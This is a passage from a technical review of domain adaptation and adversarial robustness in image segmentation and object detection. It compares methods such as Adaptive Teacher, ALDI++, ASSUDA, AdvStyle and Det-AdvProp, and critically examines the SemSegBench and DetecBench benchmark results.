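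However, the settings matter about as much as the components. Changing γ from 5 to 3 raised one version of their method from 38.2% to 42.3% on the same pair, a bigger gain than the local discriminator provided. A developer without target labels could not directly tell that 3 was the better value.

### Adaptive Teacher

Self-training gives the detector pseudo-labels for target images, but a detector's pseudo-labels can include objects that don't exist. Li, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Adaptive Teacher for Object Detection*, tried to reduce such mistakes by combining self-training with alignment. Their method, Adaptive Teacher, first trains a detector on labelled source images and copies it to create a teacher and a student. Each later step works as follows:

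1. The teacher detects objects in a lightly altered target image, such as one flipped left to right. After non-maximum suppression, the method keeps only confident boxes as pseudo-labels.
2. The student trains on the pseudo-labels and on labelled source images, with stronger changes to the images, such as altered colours and erased patches.
3. A discriminator with a gradient reversal layer aligns the student's source and target features.
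4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

The teacher benefits from the discriminator's alignment only indirectly, through the slow averaging of weights, which should gradually improve the pseudo-labels.

Li and colleagues reported 50.9% mAP for their method on Foggy Cityscapes, 9.2 points above the best earlier method and 8.2 points above a detector trained on labelled foggy images. Such a detector is often called the oracle because it uses labels that an adapted model lacks. On Clipart, the method beat the oracle by 11 points. These margins depend on how the researchers trained the oracle, so they do not by themselves show that adapting without labels works better than training with them.

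### Align and Distill: the same methods on equal terms

In *Align and Distill*, Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Adaptive Teacher and four other methods in one software framework, with the same backbone, pretraining and image size. They argued that the unadapted detector and the oracle should have every improvement that doesn't require target images. Earlier baselines lacked the stronger image alterations and averaged weights that adaptive methods had often used.

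With these additions, the unadapted detector's mAP on Foggy Cityscapes rose from 51.9% to 59.1% without training on any foggy images. In earlier comparisons, those 7.2 points would have counted as gains from adaptation. The oracle improved by 2.6 points, and none of the five rebuilt methods beat it on any dataset. On SIM10k to Cityscapes, none beat even the improved unadapted detector.

The published rankings were unreliable. For example, Adaptive Teacher originally scored 3.3 points higher on Foggy Cityscapes than MIC, the masking method also used for segmentation. But the two papers used different versions of the ground-truth labels, and MIC was ahead when both methods were tested on the same ones. When Kay and colleagues rebuilt both methods with their original type of backbone, Adaptive Teacher was clearly ahead, and the gap shrank with a newer backbone.

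They then tested alignment and self-training separately on Foggy Cityscapes:

| | Without self-training | With self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Without alignment | 59.1 | 63.7 |
| With alignment | 61.7 | 63.9 |

Alignment improves a fairly trained detector, but self-training improves it more. Adding alignment to self-training gains only 0.2 points, which is hardly more than the variation between training runs.

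A likely reason is that self-training already brings the domains together. Kay and colleagues measured the distance between source and target features and found that plain teacher-student training reduced it considerably without a discriminator. Slow averaging of the teacher was essential, as self-training scored 63.5% with an averaged teacher, but only 52.9% with a fixed teacher and 53.8% when the student served as its own teacher.

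They also compared the levels of alignment without self-training, using the weaker baseline. The third dataset pair consists of sonar images of migrating salmon, labelled for one river and unlabelled for another.

| Alignment | Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes | SIM10k to Cityscapes | Sonar, between rivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 70.8 | 65.8 |
| Image level | 55.8 | 71.8 | 65.2 |
| Instance level | 54.3 | 73.3 | 66.0 |
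| Both levels | 54.9 | 71.5 | 66.9 |

The best choice of alignment was different for each source-target pair, and image-level alignment slightly lowered the score on sonar images. Instance-level alignment worked best for adapting from SIM10k to Cityscapes, which supports Chen and colleagues' original result over Saito and colleagues' later one.

Kay and colleagues left alignment out of their method, ALDI++, because it made training less stable for little benefit. ALDI++ starts from a better-trained teacher and uses the teacher's full scores instead of keeping only confident boxes. It beat the best of the five earlier methods by 3.5 points in fog and by 5.7 points on SIM10k to Cityscapes.

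A better backbone can shrink even these gains. With a vision transformer, ALDI++ scored 81.8% on SIM10k to Cityscapes, compared with 81.7% for the unadapted detector and 89.8% for the oracle. Adaptation therefore closed almost none of the 8-point gap.

### Queries and tokens in transformers

Kay and colleagues tested only two-stage detectors based on Faster R-CNN. Transformer detectors of the DETR family have no region proposals to align. Their encoder processes a sequence of tokens that describe parts of the image, and their decoder turns a set of object queries into detections.

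*TITAN* (Ashraf and Bashir, 2025) aligns both the encoder and decoder sequences. It adds a "domain query" to each sequence, which uses attention to gather information from the whole sequence, and a discriminator classifies this query by domain. The domain query represents the overall scene in the encoder and the relationships between objects in the decoder. Further discriminators classify the individual tokens and object queries, which carry local texture and the appearance of single objects.

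TITAN also works without source images during adaptation. This matters when, for example, privacy rules prevent a hospital from sharing its scans. The discriminators still need two groups to compare, so TITAN divides the target images into those that resemble the source and those that don't. To do this, it runs the source-trained detector several times on each image with random parts of the network switched off, and multiplies the variance of the boxes by the variance of the class scores.

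TITAN treats images with high prediction variance as similar to the source. ADVENT relies on the opposite pattern in segmentation, where models are usually more certain about source images. Ashraf and Bashir say that high variance goes with high recall, perhaps because a detector that finds few objects has few predictions that can vary.

On Foggy Cityscapes, the baseline scored 35.2%. Aligning only the domain queries raised this to 40.8%, and aligning only the individual tokens and object queries raised it to 39.7%. The complete method reached 51.2%. In the encoder, the domain query added 2.3 points and token alignment added 3.3, but together they added 11.9. Ashraf and Bashir call the two forms of alignment complementary but don't explain why the combined gain is about twice the sum of the separate ones.

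The comparison with earlier methods needs similar caution. The paper gives TITAN's score on Foggy Cityscapes as 50.2% in one place and 52.2% in another. It also reports a 21.1% relative improvement over the best earlier source-free method on SIM10k to Cityscapes, but its results table lists one such method, PETS, at 57.8%, just 2 points below TITAN's 59.8%. TITAN also uses a newer detector than methods such as Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN, and Kay and colleagues had shown how much a newer network alone can raise scores.

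*Domain Adaptive Object Detection via Dual-Stream Bilevel-Cycle Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aligns features without a discriminator. The method builds on a teacher-student framework. It fits a simple linear model that predicts the teacher's pseudo-labels from target features, then trains the network so that the same model also predicts the true labels from source features. This encourages features to have the same meaning in both domains, whereas training against a discriminator only makes the two domains' features hard to tell apart.

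### Robustness or access to the target domain

An adapted detector has already trained on images from the domain it is tested on. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* that adaptation scores therefore reflect both robustness and access to the target domain. Such scores are weak evidence of how the detector would perform in a new domain.

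The Clipart experiment is an extreme case because Saito and colleagues tested on the same 1,000 drawings they had used, without labels, for adaptation. Foggy Cityscapes keeps its training and test images separate, but its unlabelled training images are foggy copies of the labelled source images.

A detector trained without any access to the target domain can lose much of its accuracy, even between datasets of the same kind. Chakraborty and colleagues trained the same Faster R-CNN design separately on two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K. On their own datasets, the two detectors scored 40.2% and 29.8% mAP, averaged over the stricter IoU thresholds. On each other's datasets, one scored 27.5% and the other 2.5%.

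This objection matters more in some applications than in others. A fishery that installs a sonar camera in a new river can collect unlabelled images there before relying on the detector, so an adaptation score is useful. A car may encounter weather or streets that its developer never recorded, so a test without access to target data is more informative.

Even the fishery would probably get lower scores than the published ones. Kay and colleagues point out that all published work on adaptive detectors, including their own, uses labelled target images to choose settings and decide which version of a model to keep. A developer without target labels couldn't do this, so Kay and colleagues regard the published scores as an upper limit on what adaptation can achieve in practice.

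## ASSUDA, attacks on adapted models and adversarial examples as a means of adaptation

Researchers usually compare adapted models on unaltered target images, so the published scores don't show how the models respond to an attack. In 2021, Yang and colleagues tested several adapted segmentation models and found that the models lost most of their accuracy on attacked images. Their own method, ASSUDA, did much better in the same test, but the attack was weak.

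Adversarial examples can also help models adapt to new domains. Training on perturbed features, colours or images has made models more accurate in those domains, even on unattacked inputs.

### One-step attacks on published models

Yang and colleagues computed perturbations on PSPNet with one step of the fast gradient sign method and added them to the Cityscapes validation images. They then used these images in a transfer attack on models adapted from GTA5 or SYNTHIA.

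One of the models was BDL, which combines image translation, adversarial alignment and self-training. The table shows its results with a VGG16 backbone after adaptation from GTA5.

| ε | mIoU | Share of clean score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 41.3 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 30.5 | 74% |
| 0.25 | 14.6 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 17% |

Neither the paper nor the instructions in its code repository, uta-smile's *ASSUDA*, gives the scale of ε. If the values are fractions of the full pixel range, 0.1 is about 26 levels out of 255 and 0.5 is about 128, a change anyone would notice. Without the scale, these scores can't safely be compared with results at 8/255.

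Zhang, Zhou and Zhang (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Adaption to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked adapted image classifiers with full access to their weights. They assumed that the attacker has no target labels either, so their attack uses the model's own predictions as labels and raises the loss against them. This works because a correct prediction matches the true label, and an incorrect one needs no attack. At the weakest of four attack strengths, accuracy mostly fell by less than 10%. At the two strongest, it fell sharply, but the images also became visibly blurred.

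### Adversarial training without target labels

Missing labels are a bigger problem for the defender. Adversarial training needs labels twice, to compute the attack and to train on the attacked image. The source images, which come from games, have labels, but robustness learned on them may not carry over to real streets.

Pseudo-labels are an imperfect substitute for ground-truth labels. If the model mistakes a patch of road for pavement, an attack based on that pseudo-label pushes the prediction away from "pavement", perhaps towards "road". Training then teaches the model to keep predicting "pavement", which strengthens the mistake.

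Another option is to require only that the model give the same output for a clean image and its attacked copy. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, explain how this can go wrong. Let $e(x)$ be the model's error rate on clean target images, $e(\tilde{x})$ its error rate on attacked ones, and $d$ the share of images on which the two predictions differ. Then

$$e(\tilde{x}) + e(x) \le d + 2e(x)$$

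If 10% of clean predictions are wrong and an attack changes 5% of predictions, the error rates on clean and attacked images add up to at most 25%. Training for agreement between clean and attacked predictions lowers $d$, but the model can do this by changing its clean predictions to match the attacked ones. In the extreme case, a model that labels every image "car" makes the same predictions on clean and attacked images. Labels on the clean images would rule this out, but the target domain has none.

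Huang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Office-31, a set of images of 31 kinds of object from three sources. Ordinary adversarial training raised the accuracy of CDAN, an adapted classifier, from 34.7% to 59.1% under attack but lowered it from 88.2% to 69.9% on clean images. The conflict was less severe for UPA, an adaptation method that uses pseudo-labels. Its accuracy rose from 14.3% to 74.9% under attack and fell by less than two points on clean images.

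### How ASSUDA works

ASSUDA attacks source images using their true labels and target images using pseudo-labels. A contrastive loss then encourages the outputs for each image and its attacked copy to agree, and a domain discriminator aligns the source and target domains, as in earlier methods.

A contrastive loss usually has the form

$$L_{con} = -\log \frac{e^{s(P, \tilde{P})/\tau}}{e^{s(P, \tilde{P})/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s(P, P_k)/\tau}}$$

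Here $P$ is the output for an image, $\tilde{P}$ is the output for its attacked copy, and the $P_k$ are outputs for other images. The function $s$ measures similarity, and $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. With a single other image, the loss is 0.13 if $s/\tau$ is 2 for the attacked copy and 0 for the other image. The loss is 0.69 if both outputs are equally similar to $P$.

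The comparison with other images guards against the collapse that Huang and colleagues describe. A model that gave the same output for every image would also give that output under attack, but its contrastive loss would stay at 0.69.

In the repository's example for SYNTHIA, the contrastive loss has a weight of 0.01 and the discriminator's loss a weight of 0.0001, so the segmentation loss has by far the largest weight. The program reads the pseudo-labels from a folder prepared in advance, so they stay fixed during the run, whereas the teacher in newer self-training methods keeps improving them.

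With the VGG16 backbone and ε = 0.25, ASSUDA scored 32.8% on GTA5 to Cityscapes, compared with 14.6% for BDL and 7.9% for AdaptSegNet, the early method that aligns label maps. ASSUDA's score under this attack was even higher than BDL's under a weaker one (ε = 0.1). FADA scored higher than ASSUDA in one setting, SYNTHIA to Cityscapes with a ResNet-101 backbone and ε = 0.5.

These results are weak evidence of robustness. The attack took only one step, and Yang and colleagues tested every model on the same adversarial images, which they had computed on PSPNet. An attacker with ASSUDA's weights could follow the model's own gradients over many steps and give more weight to the pixels it still classifies correctly, as the attacks in the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) do. A poorly chosen white-box attack can also miss a model's complete failure, as Halmosi and colleagues found with models trained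 on batches in which half the images were clean.

### Robust adaptation since 2024

Recent work has concentrated on image classifiers. Huang and colleagues train in two stages to avoid the conflict between predictions on clean and attacked images. They first adapt a model in the ordinary way and freeze it. They then train a second model on both clean and attacked target images, using the frozen model's predictions on the clean images as labels. Because the frozen model doesn't change, training on attacked images can't corrupt these labels. Labels the frozen model is less certain about get less weight.

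On Office-31, a CDAN model trained this way scored 88.0% on clean images and 87.4% under attack. The difference is suspiciously small. The attack allowed changes of up to 0.1, which is far more than 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, yet the undefended CDAN still classified 34.7% of images correctly. Undefended segmentation models and detectors usually fell almost to zero at 8/255.

Some models were more accurate under attack than on clean images. On one pair of image sources, a defended model's accuracy rose from 92.0% to 92.8%. An attack that raises accuracy isn't finding the worst perturbation. The step size of 0.05, half the budget, may be part of the reason, since an oversized step also made RobustDet look strong. Huang and colleagues also tried PGD and AutoAttack, but they trained and tested the robust model on the same target images.

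Noisy pseudo-labels remain a concern for other methods. *DART* (2024) runs PGD on target images, using pseudo-labels from a separate copy of the model. It replaces that copy only when estimated accuracy on the target data improves. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text. It trains a linear classifier on attacked source images, then gradually adds target images with confident pseudo-labels. The paper still identifies noisy pseudo-labels as a main obstacle.

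*Overlap-Aware Feature Learning for Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is an exception to the focus on classifiers. Its model labels each point in a lidar scan, a set of 3D points measured with a laser. The researchers adapted the model from simulated scans to real ones and attacked it with ten steps of PGD, using its weights and the true labels.

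The strongest attack lowered the mIoU of CosMix, the existing method the paper builds on, from 41.1% to 31.9%. The paper's defence is designed to keep the features of different classes apart, partly by comparing them with stored examples of each class. It doesn't train on attacked scans. The defended model scored 40.9% on clean scans and 37.8% under attack.

The paper's headline figure, a "maximum mIoU improvement of 14.3%", makes the gain look larger than it is. Under attack, mIoU rose by 5.9 points. The 14.3% is the difference between two relative drops. The attack lowered CosMix's score by 22.35% from its clean value, and the defended model scored 8.05% below that same value.

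This is a fairly mild white-box test of an adapted dense model. Adversarially trained segmentation models have kept much of their score after ten attack steps and lost nearly all of it after 100. Matyasko and colleagues ran their attacks for 300 iterations, but only on models trained with labels from the dataset they were tested on. No published work from 2024 to 2026 appears to have tested an adapted image segmentation model or detector with an attack as strong as SEA.

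### Perturbed features for rare classes

Adversarial examples have also been used as training data for adaptation. In *An Adversarial Perturbation Oriented Domain Adaptation Approach for Semantic Segmentation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2019), a different group from the developers of ASSUDA, wanted to help the small and rare classes that adversarial alignment tends to neglect. Bicycles, for example, make up only 0.01% of the GTA5 labels. ADVENT, the method based on prediction uncertainty, raised the average score by 7.2 points but lowered the IoU for bicycles from 36.0% to 23.3%.

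Their method perturbs the features at every position of the feature map, so a position on a bicycle gets the same treatment as one on the road. It works as follows:

1. Train the segmentation network on source images, then freeze the layers that extract features.
2. Perturb the features of source and target images to confuse a domain discriminator. For source images, also perturb them to cause wrong labels.
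3. Train the classifier, the network's last part, on both the original and the perturbed features.
4. Train the discriminator to recognise the true domain despite the perturbation, and repeat from step 2.

In the third step, source features have true labels. For target features, the classifier learns to give the same confident output with and without the perturbation.

The update for source features combines three aims:

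$$f^{k+1} = f^k + \epsilon_1\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L_{adv}) - \epsilon_2\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L_2) + \epsilon_3\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L_{seg})$$

$L_{adv}$ is the discriminator's loss, $L_{seg}$ is the segmentation loss, and $L_2$ is the distance from the original features, which keeps the change small. Taking the sign of each gradient before adding them lets every term affect the result. If the gradients were added first, as is usual, the largest would determine the sign, because they can differ by several orders of magnitude. With the chosen values $\epsilon_1 = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_3 = 0.011$, and ignoring the distance term, a feature moves by 0.021 if the two attacks push it in the same direction and by only 0.001 if they push it in opposite directions.

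With a ResNet-101 backbone, the method raised mIoU from 36.6% without adaptation to 45.9% on GTA5 to Cityscapes, and from 38.6% to 53.1% on 13 classes of SYNTHIA to Cityscapes. Bicycle IoU in the GTA5 test rose from 36.0% to 39.6%, while single-level AdaptSegNet lowered it to 32.5%.

Some of the gain comes from the segmentation loss, which approximates IoU, and from rewarding confident predictions. Without perturbations, these two changes brought the SYNTHIA score to 44.8%. The perturbations therefore supplied 8.3 of the 14.5 points. Where to apply them also made a large difference:

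| Perturbation applied to | mIoU, SYNTHIA to Cityscapes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.8 |
| Image pixels | 50.4 |
| Features after the first block of layers | 45.0 |
| Features after the second block | 49.8 |
| Features after the third block | 50.6 |
| Features after the fourth block | 53.1 |

A one-step attack was good enough for this purpose, scoring 52.9%, almost the same as the usual three steps. The experiments measured accuracy only on clean images. There is little reason to expect the model to resist attacks on pixels, because the layers that turn pixels into features are frozen after the first training stage, which uses only clean source images.

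### AdvStyle and perturbed colours

An adaptation method needs images from the target domain, which a developer may not have. Domain generalisation tries to prepare a model for new domains using only source images. *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation* (Zhong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) does this with AdvStyle, an attack on an image's overall colours.

AdvStyle describes the style of an image with six numbers, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its red, green and blue channels. It moves these numbers one step in the direction that raises the segmentation loss, then rebuilds the image:

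$$\mu^+ = \mu + \gamma\nabla_\mu L, \qquad \sigma^+ = \sigma + \gamma\nabla_\sigma L, \qquad x^+ = \sigma^+\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu^+$$

The step size γ is 3. Suppose a channel has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40, and the attack changes them to 110 and 50. A pixel value of 100 becomes 110, and a value of 140 becomes 160. These changes would exceed a budget of 8/255, but the attack transforms every pixel in the channel by the same rule, so objects keep their outlines and the original labels still apply. The model trains on both the original and the altered image.

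Zhong and colleagues trained DeepLabV3+ on GTA5 and tested it on three datasets of real street scenes: Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary. The table gives the average mIoU with a ResNet-50 backbone. The right-hand column gives the results when random colour changes and blur, both common alterations, were also applied to the training images.

| Method | Alone | With colour changes and blur |
|---|---|---|
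| None | 22.9 | 27.4 |
| Adversarial change to each pixel | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Random change of style | – | 33.1 |
| AdvStyle | 35.3 | 37.4 |

Random changes of style alone would have produced more than half of AdvStyle's 10-point gain over the stronger baseline. Choosing the changes adversarially added another 4.3 points. Changing each pixel separately was less effective, perhaps because it does little to imitate the differences in colour and light between datasets.

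The gain also depended on the backbone. With ResNet-101, AdvStyle raised the average from 31.5% to 37.3%, no higher than with the smaller ResNet-50. Adding AdvStyle to ISW, a method that removes style information inside the network, brought the ResNet-101 model to 43.4% on Cityscapes. AdaptSegNet had reached 42.4% using unlabelled Cityscapes images, though with an older segmentation network.

### Det-AdvProp and perturbed images for detectors

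Zhang and Wang's adversarial training made detectors more resistant to attack but much less accurate on clean images. In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) used a similar procedure to raise clean accuracy. Their method, Det-AdvProp, also attacks the classification loss and the localisation loss separately and keeps whichever resulting image has the higher total loss.

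It differs in three ways. The detector trains on each clean image as well as its attacked copy. The perturbation has a strength of only 1, apparently one level out of 255. The detector also uses separate batch normalisation layers for clean and attacked images, because their feature statistics differ and sharing the layers would disturb the processing of clean images. After training, the developer discards the layers for attacked images, and the detector runs at its normal speed.

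Chen, Xie and colleagues trained six sizes of EfficientDet, a one-stage detector, on COCO. They also tested the detectors on COCO-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the same images. They used PASCAL VOC only for testing. The table gives mAP, averaged over the stricter IoU thresholds, for the smallest and largest detectors.

| Test images | Smallest, normal training | Smallest, Det-AdvProp | Largest, normal training | Largest, Det-AdvProp |
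|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 34.3 | 34.7 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| COCO-C | 21.4 | 22.2 | 31.4 | 33.7 |
| PASCAL VOC | 55.6 | 55.9 | 67.4 | 68.2 |

Across all six model sizes, Det-AdvProp improved results by 0.3 to 0.8 points on COCO, 0.8 to 2.7 on COCO-C and 0.2 to 0.8 on VOC. It helped most with random noise, which is more like a small perturbation than a change of dataset is. Only the VOC test involves a shift between datasets, so Det-AdvProp does help adaptation, but only slightly.

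Larger detectors tolerated stronger perturbations. At a strength of 3, the smallest detector scored 34.1% on COCO, slightly worse than with normal training, while the largest still gained 0.3 points. Choosing the more damaging of two attacks made little difference. On COCO-C, the second-largest detector scored 32.8% with this rule and 32.7% when the attack targeted the total loss.

Chen, Xie and colleagues also tried backbones from classifiers trained on perturbed images. These classifiers were more accurate than ordinary ones, but the advantage disappeared after the detectors trained on clean COCO images. The robust backbones in Li, Chen and Hu's later work may have kept their benefit because those detectors trained on attacked images throughout.

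## SemSegBench and DetecBench, a test of whether accuracy, attack resistance and performance under shift go together

Most of the experiments so far test a few models against either attacks or new domains. They don't show whether a model that performs well under one also performs well under the other, or whether a developer can simply pick the model with the best score on clean images. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) addresses both questions with 6,139 evaluations of 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors.

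More accurate models usually did better on corrupted images, such as blurred or snowy ones. Accuracy was much more weakly linked to attack resistance, but many models scored so close to zero under attack that no link could have shown up.

### What the benchmark covers

| | Segmentation (SemSegBench) | Detection (DetecBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 76 | 61 |
| Training data | ADE20K, Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC | COCO, with two detectors trained on PASCAL VOC |
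| Main attacks, 20 steps each | PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD | PGD, BIM (PGD without a random start) |
| Budget | 8/255, plus a limit on Euclidean length | 8/255 |
| Synthetic corruptions | 15 | 25 |
| Real shifts | Night, rain, snow, fog | None |

The benchmark counts each trained copy of a segmentation design as a separate model, so a design trained on three datasets accounts for three of the 76. Most of the analysis uses ADE20K, for which the benchmark lists about 25 models.

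Both benchmarks use the same 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at strength three of five. DetecBench adds ten more, about half of which use depth estimates to look more realistic. The real-world shifts come from ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in bad conditions, and apply only to models trained on Cityscapes.

Two scores summarise the results for each model:

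$$\text{ReM} = \min_{a \,\in\, \text{attacks}} S(a), \qquad \text{GAM}_3 = \min_{c \,\in\, \text{corruptions}} S(c)$$

Here $S$ is the mIoU of a segmentation model or the mAP of a detector. The Reliability Measure (ReM) is the lowest score under any of the attacks. The Generalization Ability Measure (GAM) is the lowest score under any of the corruptions, and the 3 gives the strength of the corruptions. If a model scores 6% under PGD, 3% under SegPGD and 0.2% under CosPGD, its ReM is 0.2%. The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) is stricter because it can use a different attack for each image.

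A single bad result determines either score. Every detector has a very low GAM because detectors failed almost completely on three of the depth-based corruptions (fog and two kinds of motion blur).

### How the scores were related

| Scores compared | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy and attack resistance | None at 8/255, strong with the Euclidean limit | Weak or none |
| Clean accuracy and performance under corruption | Positive | Strong |
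| Attack resistance and performance under corruption | None at 8/255, positive but not strong with the Euclidean limit | None |

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* describes these correlations in words, and its descriptions are inconsistent. For segmentation, it calls the link between clean accuracy and performance under corruption "some correlation" in one place and strong in another. For detection, it first calls the link between clean accuracy and attack resistance "weak positive", then says in the conclusion that there is none.

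The missing correlations at 8/255 mean little because CosPGD brought nearly every segmentation model close to zero. If one model scores 0.1% and another 0.3%, their order is mostly chance. A smaller budget would help only if it were very small, since Croce and colleagues' normally trained UPerNet had already dropped to 0.6% mIoU at 1/255. The very low GAM scores cause the same problem for detectors.

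The Euclidean attack separated the models better, probably because it was much milder. Each step had a length of 0.1, so 20 steps could move an image by at most 2 from its starting point. Changing every value in a 512 × 512 colour image by 8/255 would move it by about 28.

Attack strength also mattered for detectors. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method, most detectors' scores correlated strongly with their clean accuracy, so a weak attack apparently leaves much of the original ranking in place.

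Segmentation designs that did well on clean ADE20K images also did well on clean Cityscapes images, but rankings on the two datasets agreed only weakly under corruption and under the Euclidean attack.

### Synthetic weather and real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) gives exact figures for the real shifts, as Pearson correlations (from −1 to 1) between models' mIoU on synthetic corruptions and their mIoU on ACDC.

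| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The SemSegBench and DetecBench paper concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones when comparing models, though not for every type of corruption. It also says researchers don't need to collect images of real shifts, but its results for fog and night contradict this. Performance in synthetic fog accounts for only about 12% of the differences between models in real fog, as measured by the squared correlation.

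Models can lose different amounts of accuracy in the two tests even when the results are highly correlated. For example, a model could rank first in both but lose 10 points in synthetic snow and 40 in real snow.

### Architecture, backbone and size

Models with transformer backbones did clearly better under corruption than those with convolutional backbones in both tasks. The one exception in detection was ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that nearly matched the transformers. Under attack, detectors with transformer backbones had only a slight advantage.

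However, the segmentation comparison in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* wrongly lists InternImage as a transformer backbone, although it is built from convolutions. InternImage was also the best model under corruption, so moving it to the convolutional group would presumably narrow the gap.

Model size was less closely linked to the three scores than studies of image classifiers had suggested. In segmentation, size had a moderate link with accuracy on clean images and a weaker one with attack resistance and performance under shift. In detection, the link was moderate for all three.

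The detector's design mattered mainly on clean images. Detectors that use object queries, such as the DETR family, had the highest clean accuracy, but only a few with large Swin transformer backbones also led under attack or corruption. TOOD, a one-stage detector, resisted attacks relatively well with a Swin backbone but was among the weakest with a ConvNeXt backbone. With adversarial pretraining, however, a ConvNeXt backbone gave the best results in Li, Chen and Hu's experiments, so how a backbone is trained can matter more than its architecture.

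### Mask2Former and InternImage

Mask2Former and InternImage are both recent, accurate segmentation designs. On ADE20K, Mask2Former scored higher under both kinds of attack, although it has far fewer parameters. InternImage scored higher under corruption. The attack scores aren't comparable, so the apparent trade-off between resisting attacks and coping with shift may not be real.

SegPGD and CosPGD need a separate loss for each pixel, which Mask2Former's implementation doesn't provide. Mask2Former was therefore tested only with PGD, while InternImage's ReM is its worst result under three attacks. In the example above, a model tested only with PGD would have scored 6% instead of 0.2%.

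The benchmark's developers doubted Mask2Former's result and retested it alongside a small SegFormer, another transformer model, using a quarter of the attack budget but twice as many steps. Mask2Former's mIoU fell to 0.35% and SegFormer's to 3.8%, so Mask2Former, which had looked slightly more robust than the rest, was now the weaker of the two. They concluded that Mask2Former is harder to attack, not more robust, perhaps because its masked attention produces sparse features. They did not repeat the test on InternImage, so it is still unclear whether InternImage or Mask2Former resists attacks better.

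### Undefended models and generic attacks

Nearly all the models were trained normally, so the benchmark shows how architectures differ without a defence. An appendix lists published scores for a few adversarially trained segmentation models, but these scores can be misleading. The appendix gives DDC-AT an mIoU of 23.0% after ten steps of CosPGD, while SEA reduced a DDC-AT model to zero at the same budget. Some PIR-AT entries also appear to be in the wrong column, since one shows a higher mIoU under attack (79.5%) than on clean images (75.2%).

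*SemSegBench and DetecBench* argues that 20 attack steps are enough to compare models, but its own test of Mask2Former suggests otherwise. More steps would matter most for defended models, such as Gu and colleagues' PSPNet, which lost most of the accuracy it had left after 20 steps by the time the attack reached 100.

For detectors, the benchmark uses only generic attacks because specialised ones would need adapting to each architecture. This choice may favour transformers. Jayasundara and colleagues note that most earlier attacks targeted convolutional detectors and transfer poorly to transformers. DetecBench lists DINO, a DETR-family detector, among those that resisted attack well with a large backbone. But the attack on attention scores reduced DINO-Swin-L's mAP almost to zero with the same budget and half as many steps.

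DetecBench also doesn't test detectors under real shifts, which can greatly reduce accuracy. In tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO scored 37.6% mAP on COCO, 20.6% on Cityscapes and 13.1% on BDD100K. The same design trained on Cityscapes scored only 1.5% on COCO. Matching its predicted classes to COCO classes with similar names raised this to 3.0%, so different labels explain little of the drop. These results cover only one detector design, so they can't show whether DetecBench's rankings would hold under real shifts.

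### What a correlation can show about cause

A correlation across models can help a developer choose between existing ones. If clean accuracy and accuracy under corruption rise together, the model that is more accurate on clean images will usually be more accurate on snowy ones too. But the correlation doesn't mean that improving a model's clean accuracy would make it more robust, because the models also differ in age, size, architecture and pretraining data.

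The overall trend can even be the opposite of the trend within each family. Suppose two convolutional networks score 40% and 45% on clean images, and 15% and 13% on corrupted ones. Two transformers score 50% and 55% on clean images, and 28% and 26% on corrupted ones. Across all four models, the correlation between clean and corrupted scores is 0.82, but within each family the model that scores higher on clean images scores lower on corrupted ones.

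The choice of models also affects the result. About half of the 25 ADE20K models are different sizes of SegFormer or InternImage, so the set contains far fewer than 25 independent designs. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy and raises attack resistance, so adding many adversarially trained models could turn a positive correlation between the two negative.

Evidence about causes has to come from experiments that change one factor at a time, as when Li, Chen and Hu replaced only a detector's backbone.

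### Foundation models and text prompts

The benchmark includes two detectors that look for objects named in text, GLIP and MM Grounding DINO. The paper is inconsistent about MM Grounding DINO, listing it among the detectors that resisted attack well but later saying that computing resources were too limited to attack it. No 2026 study appears to have repeated the whole comparison on foundation models, but several cover parts of it.

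*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 segmentation models on photographs edited by an image generator. The edits changed an object's colour, material, size or position, or the weather or style of the whole image. The open-vocabulary models, which can segment classes named in text instead of a fixed list, were no more robust than the others to changes in size and position, despite stronger backbones and much more training data. The study did not include attacks.

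Attacks on text-prompted segmentation have concentrated on SAM3, the successor to the Segment Anything Model. Given a short phrase, SAM3 outlines every matching object in an image. It scores each candidate object $i$ as

$$s_i = \sigma(\ell_i)\,\sigma(p)$$

where $\sigma(\ell_i)$ is the probability that the candidate matches the phrase and $\sigma(p)$ is the probability that the image contains the concept at all. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95, a candidate scores 0.86 and passes a threshold of 0.5. If an attack lowers the second probability to 0.5, the score drops to 0.45 and SAM3 discards the candidate. The same change lowers the score of every other candidate too.

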